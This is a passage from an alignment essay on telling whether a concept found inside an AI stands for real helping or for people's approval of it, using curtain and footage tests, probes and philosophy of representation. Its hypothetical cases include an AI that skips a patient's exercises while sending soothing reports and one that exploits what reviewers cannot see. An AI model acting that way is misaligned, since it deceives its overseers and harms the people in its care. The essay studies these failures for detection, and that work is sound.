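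If the candidate is the helping variable, turning it down should make the AI predict worse health for the woman. If it is the judgment variable, turning it down should change what the AI predicts her son will say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI predicts clots in 1% of patients who get the drug and 4% of those who don't. It also predicts a 90% chance that a satisfied son will thank the nurse and a 5% chance that a son who has seen a swap will. In the scene, the nurse gives the real drug.

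| What the designers turn down | Curtain closed: clot | Curtain closed: thanks | Curtain open: clot | Curtain open: thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 90% | 1% | 90% |
| Helping | 4% | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Judgment | 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| A mixture of both | 4% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

With the curtain open, a candidate that represents only helping gives the same results as one that mixes helping with judgment. Helping usually causes approval, so if the AI comes to represent the woman as not helped, it will also expect her son to object. With the curtain closed, the son can't see whether she was helped, so a change in the forecast of his thanks means that the candidate contains some judgment. The designers should therefore run the test on effects in scenes where the observer can't see what happened.

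Approval can affect health as well. In the salt-water version, turning judgment down might lower the forecast of a clot, because a dissatisfied son would call a doctor, who would fix the problem. Using a shorter forecast period would reduce this effect but leave less time for a clot to form.

Nguyen and Salim ran an experiment with a similar logic. They reduced a model's attention to a claim while it answered whether the user believed the claim and whether the claim was true. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy about the user's belief in false claims rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy about whether those claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. Designers would look for this pattern, where one kind of answer changes and the other mostly doesn't. But Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the 10 models that clearly improved.

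### Why a concept might have no effects

Turning down the helping variable may not change the AI's forecast, even when the designers have found the right variable. The AI can forecast the clot from the contents of the syringe. If it separately works out that the nurse is helping but never uses that conclusion to predict anything, changing the conclusion won't change the forecast. The designers could still attach valence to the concept, and the AI would still pursue it.

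This matters when the concept might be the AI's estimate of the verdict of an imagined onlooker who knows everything, a possibility that no test on known scenes could rule out. An imaginary onlooker doesn't treat patients or thank nurses, so changing that estimate should leave both forecasts unchanged. The test on effects should therefore distinguish the estimate from a helping variable that influences the forecasts, but not from one that is a dead end, since changing a dead end would leave them unchanged too.

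A test would be more likely to show the concept's effects in scenes with less detail. If the AI learns only that a neighbour helped an old woman all winter, it can't trace each meal and cleared path, so it has to predict her health in spring from that general fact. If helping is a natural abstraction in Wentworth's sense, it should affect predictions about distant things, so designers should look for its effects there. If it isn't, the test may never show an effect.

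A missing effect can also have more mundane explanations. Prakash and colleagues' work on linked copies shows that changing one copy of a piece of information may have no effect while another copy conflicts with it. The direction that Zhu and colleagues' probe found for a character's belief had almost no effect by itself. Finding an effect is therefore stronger evidence than finding none.

### States the AI would never enter

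An effect can also mislead. When the designers weaken the AI's representation of helping in a scene where the nurse gives the real drug, the AI's activity represents a woman who is getting the right treatment but isn't being helped. The AI may never have been in such a state during training. If its forecasts then change, the cause may be that its activity has become disordered. The extra unrecognisable answers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment are probably a mild case of this.

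Smaller pushes reduce the risk. Pushes of the same size along random directions are also a useful comparison, because they should have much less effect than a push along the candidate.

Copying activity from another scene, as Prakash and colleagues did, avoids some of the problem because every number comes from a state the AI actually entered. But if the designers copy everything from the version with salt water, they also copy the AI's representation of salt water, and the forecast of a clot will rise whatever the candidate stands for. Copying only the activity along the candidate's direction again produces a combination the AI may never have encountered. Prakash and colleagues copied the full activity in some experiments and a narrower part of it in others, and the results agreed. Similar agreement would be reassuring about a candidate for helping, though the full copy would have to leave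 out the syringe.

### Cases that nobody can label

Suppose the doctor prescribes an established drug, and the nurse secretly gives a new one that nobody has tested properly. No expert can say whether she has helped, so the scene can't be used in a test that compares the candidate with the right answer.

The designers can still open and close the curtain. The son will be upset if he sees the nurse ignore the prescription, but not otherwise. The curtain doesn't affect whether the new drug works. If the candidate's activity falls when the curtain opens, that activity depends on somebody's view of the scene, and the designers can learn this without knowing whether the drug works.

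The same approach also applies to the concept that caused the most trouble in the tests on known cases, the AI's model of the designers' own verdict. Designers can't label a flaw they have missed, but they can control how much they appear to see. They could take a thousand recordings of nurses at work and show each one to the AI twice, once as if the reviewers would get the footage from every camera and once as if they would get only half of it. In most recordings the missing half will contain nothing important, so even a variable for the reviewers' verdict will stay the same. In some it will contain a mistake or a theft that the AI has noticed. If the candidate rises in those cases when the reviewers lose the footage, it is tracking what they would think, and the designers can learn this without finding the mistake or theft themselves.

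Hiding footage from everyone at once would cover many observers in a single comparison, including ones the designers hadn't thought of. It wouldn't cover the imagined onlooker who knows everything, because hiding the footage wouldn't change what that onlooker knows.

A candidate that passes isn't necessarily the right one. The AI's representations of the syringe's contents and of the weather are also unaffected by the curtain. The designers still need known cases to show that the candidate is related to helping. Interventions can then show whether it depends on who is looking.

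### What the designers have to know already

To change the son's view, the designers have to know what the AI thinks it is. If the AI has inferred that he is a pharmacist who can recognise the drug by its colour, closing the curtain won't hide the swap from him. In the test with the reviewers, the AI has to believe that they will see only half of the footage. Otherwise their view hasn't changed as far as the AI is concerned, and a variable for their verdict will pass the test.

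They also need some idea of which facts matter to the AI. They don't have to know whether the new drug works, but the swap tests the helping variable only if the AI thinks the drugs differ. If the AI had concluded from the woman's chart that she was in no danger of a clot, the helping variable might not change when salt water replaced the drug. The designers could then wrongly think they had found the son's verdict.

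The AI's prediction about health may be the hardest to identify. Designers can read its prediction of what the son will say, because that prediction ends in words, but a clot is inside the woman's leg. If they ask the AI about the clot, it may answer with what a doctor would write on the chart. If they look inside the AI for activity that represents a clot, they are doing another search, which could find activity that represents "a doctor thinks there is a clot" instead.

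When a scan will show whether there is a clot, they can get around this by reading the AI's forecast of the image. For a clot that nobody will ever scan, they would have to find the AI's concept of a clot, check it on patients who did have scans, and rely on it for those who didn't. This is easier than finding the AI's concept of helping, because people rarely disagree about what a clot is, but the concept they find could still be one that follows the doctors' judgment wherever the doctors can check.

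## Is there always a fact about which concept was found?

These tests rest on the assumption, possibly wrong, that the located concept already stands for either helping or people's judgment of helping. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a brain state about a cat rather than about something that looks like one, and in some of their examples there may be no right answer. If the located concept were like those examples, even perfect tests could not show which of the two it stands for.

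### Crumpled paper and cats

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The person is mistaken, but according to the theory, the state represents "cat or crumpled paper" because both have caused it, so the person was right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is an "or" statement).

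A candidate for the concept of helping has the same problem if it is active for both real help and convincing fakes. It might stand for helping, in which case activating for fakes is a mistake. Or it might stand for "help or a convincing fake", which is roughly what people would call helping, in which case activating for fakes is correct. A list of the scenes that activate it fits both interpretations.

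Measuring how much information the candidate carries doesn't settle which concept was found either. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person wearing prisms, who at first reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal state carries as much information about the object as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't explain why the state is mistaken.

Some causes of thoughts are neither correct nor mistaken. Hearing about a friend's childhood dog may remind you of your childhood cat, even though you haven't confused the two. Evocation relies on causes like this. When a character in a video says "human flourishing", the AI may think of flourishing without supposing that anyone in the video is flourishing.

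### The frog and the bacterium

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and so catches flies. Its visual state could mean "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing", and a frog that snaps at a drifting speck of soot has made a mistake only if the state means "fly". Fodor argued that evolution doesn't determine which meaning is right. If nearly all the small, dark, moving things in a pond are flies, a frog does equally well by snapping at either.

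The philosopher Fred Dretske described a related difficulty, the *distance problem*. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet above them can draw them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. The magnets may have wrongly indicated that there was no oxygen above, or they may have correctly indicated the local magnetic field, the nearer sign of what the bacteria need.

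If an AI learns about helping from what people write, an act affects someone's opinion of it, and that opinion affects the words the AI learns from. The opinion is then closer to the AI in the causal chain than the act is, and the AI's state could represent either one. If the AI learns from video clips instead, the closer sign of helping is how the scene looks, and onlookers' opinions are a separate effect of the same scene.

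Dretske suggested that a creature represents a remote thing, rather than the nearer signs of it, if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because no fixed list of signs would then cover them all. (Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is finite after all.) An AI could learn about a damaged spare tyre from video, a garage's records or the sound of the tyre, so its concept could stand for more than an appearance. But it could also learn the onlookers' opinion from their faces, remarks and online comments. Dretske's condition may therefore distinguish a concept of helping from a concept of what looks like helping, but not from a concept of what onlookers judge to be helping.

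### Three answers

Many philosophers answer these problems by appealing to function. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but evolution selected it for the pumping. Similarly, a state may represent what evolution selected it to track, even when the state is mistaken. But function doesn't settle what the frog's state represents, because detecting small, dark, moving things and getting fed both contributed to the frog's survival.

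Ruth Millikan looks at the state's *consumer*, the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system did its job only when food was there, so she concludes that the state means "frog food". Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. A frog's eyes don't respond to nutritional value, and evolution couldn't have selected a sensitivity they never had, so she concludes that the state means something small, dark and moving. On Fodor's own theory, a state that both cats and paper can cause means "cat" because paper can cause it only because cats do, while cats would still cause it if paper never did.

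AIs didn't evolve in this way, but that may not matter. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who allows functions to come from learning and feedback as well as from evolution. The three answers then apply to the concept found in the AI roughly as follows.

| What fixes the meaning | The concept stands for helping if | It stands for the verdict if |
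|---|---|---|
| What its consumer needs (Millikan) | The AI uses it to predict how the driver's journey will go | The AI uses it to predict what onlookers will say |
| What produces it (Neander) | It formed as a response to what happens to drivers | It formed as a response to signs of approval |
| Which cause depends on which (Fodor) | Fakes activate it only because real help does | Real help activates it only because people would call it help |

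The answers can conflict. A concept might form as a response to approval and later become useful mainly for predicting people's health. Paul Pietroski imagined an extreme case involving colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which have a mutation that produces a state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy red things, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way". But Pietroski points out that these kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf.

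Anyone trying to keep the kimu alive should care more about the flag than about correctly naming its state. The same goes for the AI that looks after the stroke patient. Even if the right theory implied that the concept found in the AI meant "helping" and that the AI was misapplying it to soothing reports, the AI would still drop the man's exercises and write the reports. Designers can leave the theory of meaning unsettled if they know what would activate the concept in the situations the AI could bring about.

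The edit to the value function complicates this because it gives the concept a new consumer. The world model has always used the concept for prediction, but the value function has never used it to choose plans. A similar case is Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person that lightning accidentally creates from a swamp. Shea's view, as Landau and Keren report it, is that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he acts and learns from the results. By analogy, the concept's content for the value function may be unsettled at first, and the AI's later learning may settle it without the designers' input.

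### Before the AI can tell the difference

If nothing in the frog distinguishes a fly from a speck of soot, there may be no fact about which one the frog's state represents. The question is easier to settle for an AI that already has separate variables for helping and for human judgment, because we can compare a candidate concept with each.

The doubt is more serious for an AI early in training that hasn't yet learned to distinguish helping from only seeming to help. It may have a single concept where a more fully trained AI has two. Similarly, the word "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which chemists distinguished only in the nineteenth century. Earlier buyers who asked for jade didn't mean one rather than the other.

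This weakens the case for searching before the AI understands its labellers. An early search may avoid the judgment variable only because the concept hasn't yet split. If the designers give the undivided concept a high valence, the AI's learning algorithm will determine how much of it each resulting concept inherits. It would be safer to search after teaching the AI the difference, for example with stories in which a kind stranger turns out to be a thief.

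### Interpretations that come cheap

A similar argument applies to the reporter in ELK. Even if designers could guarantee that it was a translator, which matches each human word with something inside the predictor, the teacher's answers would be the only check on the matching. Any matching that made those answers true would therefore pass training. The reporter might match "diamond" with the predictor's representation of an egg, if an egg happened to be in the room whenever the teacher reported a diamond.

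Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem gives a general version of this. It implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation, which can be built from numbers alone. So a reporter could work out what the teacher would say, then choose an interpretation of the predictor that made it true. The reporter would technically be a translator, but it would give the same answers as a human simulator.

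Such interpretations are easier to find when the reporter can choose more freely. Suppose the predictor has a million entries that switch on and off at random and have nothing to do with helping. The table shows how many single entries, and how many pairs of entries, would match every label by chance. A pair counts as active when exactly one of its entries is active.

| Labelled clips | Single entries that match | Pairs that match |
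|---|---|---|
| 10 | 977 | 488 million |
| 20 | About 1 | 477,000 |
| 40 | Almost certainly none | 0.45 on average |

A search for single entries soon runs out of chance matches. A probe is more flexible, and one that reads 5,000 neurons can usually fit any labels on 5,000 clips. Testing the probe on new clips exposes chance matches, but it doesn't expose a probe that has found the judgment variable.

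Comparing one AI with another has a similar weakness. Landau and Keren argue that similar structure doesn't fix what any state is about. Two AIs that had both learned the onlookers' verdict, for example, would match each other very well. Landau and Keren make this argument against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that large models come to organise information in similar ways because they all approach the structure of one reality, and which seems to support Wentworth's natural abstractions. They also cite a 2026 follow-up paper that corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow, and found that much of the reported similarity disappeared.

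A concept's history might narrow the choice. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from them. Designers who saved copies of the AI throughout training could trace a candidate back to when it formed and see what it helped to predict at the time. That would be evidence about its original function, though the AI might now use it for other things.

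### Standards for a representation

The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a practical standard for when a pattern of activity represents a property while a model performs a task. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for the task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property.

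A judgment variable easily meets the information condition for helping. It matches helping on 960 of the thousand clips, so it carries about 0.76 bits of information about helping, out of a possible 1 bit.

Harding would test for use by removing the information about the property, leaving the activity otherwise unchanged, and seeing whether the model does worse. She warns that the same activity can carry information about several properties, so removing information about one may damage information about another. This would be hard to avoid with helping and judgment, because most of the information a judgment variable carries about helping is also information about judgment.

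The misrepresentation condition is more useful here. For Harding, a state is incorrect if it leads the rest of the model to treat an input as having a property it lacks, which usually makes the model do worse at its task. Suppose the candidate is active for a damaged spare. If the model's task is to predict the driver's journey, its forecast will be worse, so the candidate has misrepresented helping. If the task is to predict what onlookers will say, the forecast will be right, so the candidate has correctly represented their verdict. The same state could therefore represent helping in one task and people's judgment of helping in another.

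*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account of representation should not depend on the task in this way. It also drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. The objection is reasonable for a general theory, but designers mainly care about one task, choosing what the AI does. Relative to that task, a candidate that favours plans with damaged spares misrepresents helping.

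*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for when an internal state counts as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it fits together logically and survives rewording. A model that rates "Paris is in France" as true should rate "Paris is not in France" as false.
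- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to output. If researchers push the model's activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it might recommend a newspaper for the rain.

Herrmann and Levinstein don't think accuracy or coherence is enough on its own. In earlier work, they tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". They also point out that usable test sets can't distinguish "true" from "true and believed by most Westerners".

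The standards would exclude many poor candidates for helping, such as a concept that worked for tyres but not for medicine. But a variable for a well-informed onlooker's verdict could still do well on all four. It would usually be right, be fairly consistent, apply to every kind of help, and be useful to the AI for predicting people. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a language model may have no state that meets their standards, in which case they think it wouldn't be very useful to say that the model has beliefs. Designers should also be prepared to find that nothing in the AI could reasonably be called a concept of helping.

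### What the person wants

Whether someone is helped, unlike where a diamond is, depends partly on what that person wants. If a carer fastens an old man's coat while he is trying to relearn how to do it himself, onlookers will probably call it helping. They can see everything that happens and still be wrong, because they don't know what he wants.

His wants also differ from his own verdict, since he can be mistaken about whether he got what he wanted.

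| Scene | The person gets what they want | The person would say they were helped | An onlooker would say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carer fastens the coat of a man who wants to do it himself | No | No | Yes |
| A stranger fits a spare that he has secretly damaged | No | Yes | Yes |
| A neighbour secretly pays a family's gas bill, and they assume the company made an error | Yes | No | No |

The AI has to model somebody's mind to fill in any of these columns, so finding that a candidate depends on such a model doesn't show that it is the judgment variable. Designers need to know whether the candidate depends on what the recipient wants or on what somebody believes about the act. Suppose the old man is tired today and would like the carer to fasten his coat. The helping variable should rise, but the verdict of an onlooker who doesn't know this should stay the same.

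What people want doesn't always settle what would help them, because their wants can conflict. The man recovering from a stroke wants to skip tonight's exercises and also wants to walk in the spring. An AI could know both wishes, and exactly how doing or skipping the exercises would affect his legs, without knowing which would help him more.

### Is being helped like being funny?

Whether some concepts apply may depend entirely on human judgment. On one common view, a joke is funny if it would amuse suitable people under good conditions, and there is no further fact that they could all have missed. Philosophers call such concepts *response-dependent*. The concept of a blood clot is different, because someone can have a clot whatever anybody thinks.

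Whether something helps seems to depend partly on facts independent of human judgment and partly on judgment itself. What onlookers think doesn't change the state of the spare or the old man's wishes. But whether a loan helps a gambler, once every fact about him is known, may depend only on what thoughtful people would conclude. If so, there is no further fact about helping in that case for the AI's concept to track, and designers who found the thoughtful verdict would have found the right thing. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think even ideal judges could be wrong about what is good for a person.

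Fodor raised a comparable puzzle about properties that always occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply: if two properties have all the same causal powers, they may be one property, and if their powers differ, a theory can tell them apart by that difference. If helping and an ideal verdict agreed on every possible plan, the AI would have the same preferences whichever one its designers rewarded, so the choice wouldn't matter to them.

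Even for jokes, actual verdicts can be wrong. An AI that valued an audience's laughter could pump laughing gas into the theatre, but its jokes would be no funnier, because people breathing laughing gas aren't judging under good conditions. A verdict on helping is a safe substitute for helping only if the judges know the relevant facts and the AI can't gain anything by changing what they believe or care about. The daughter who reads the evening reports meets neither condition. An imagined judge who knows everything and keeps the standards people have now comes much closer to meeting both.

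Agreement on ordinary scenes is also too weak a test, because a planner also considers unusual ones. Suppose helping and the verdict conflict in only 1 of every 10,000 plans. An AI that considers 1,000 random plans has about a 10% chance of finding at least one conflict. If it considers 100,000, the chance is over 99.99%.
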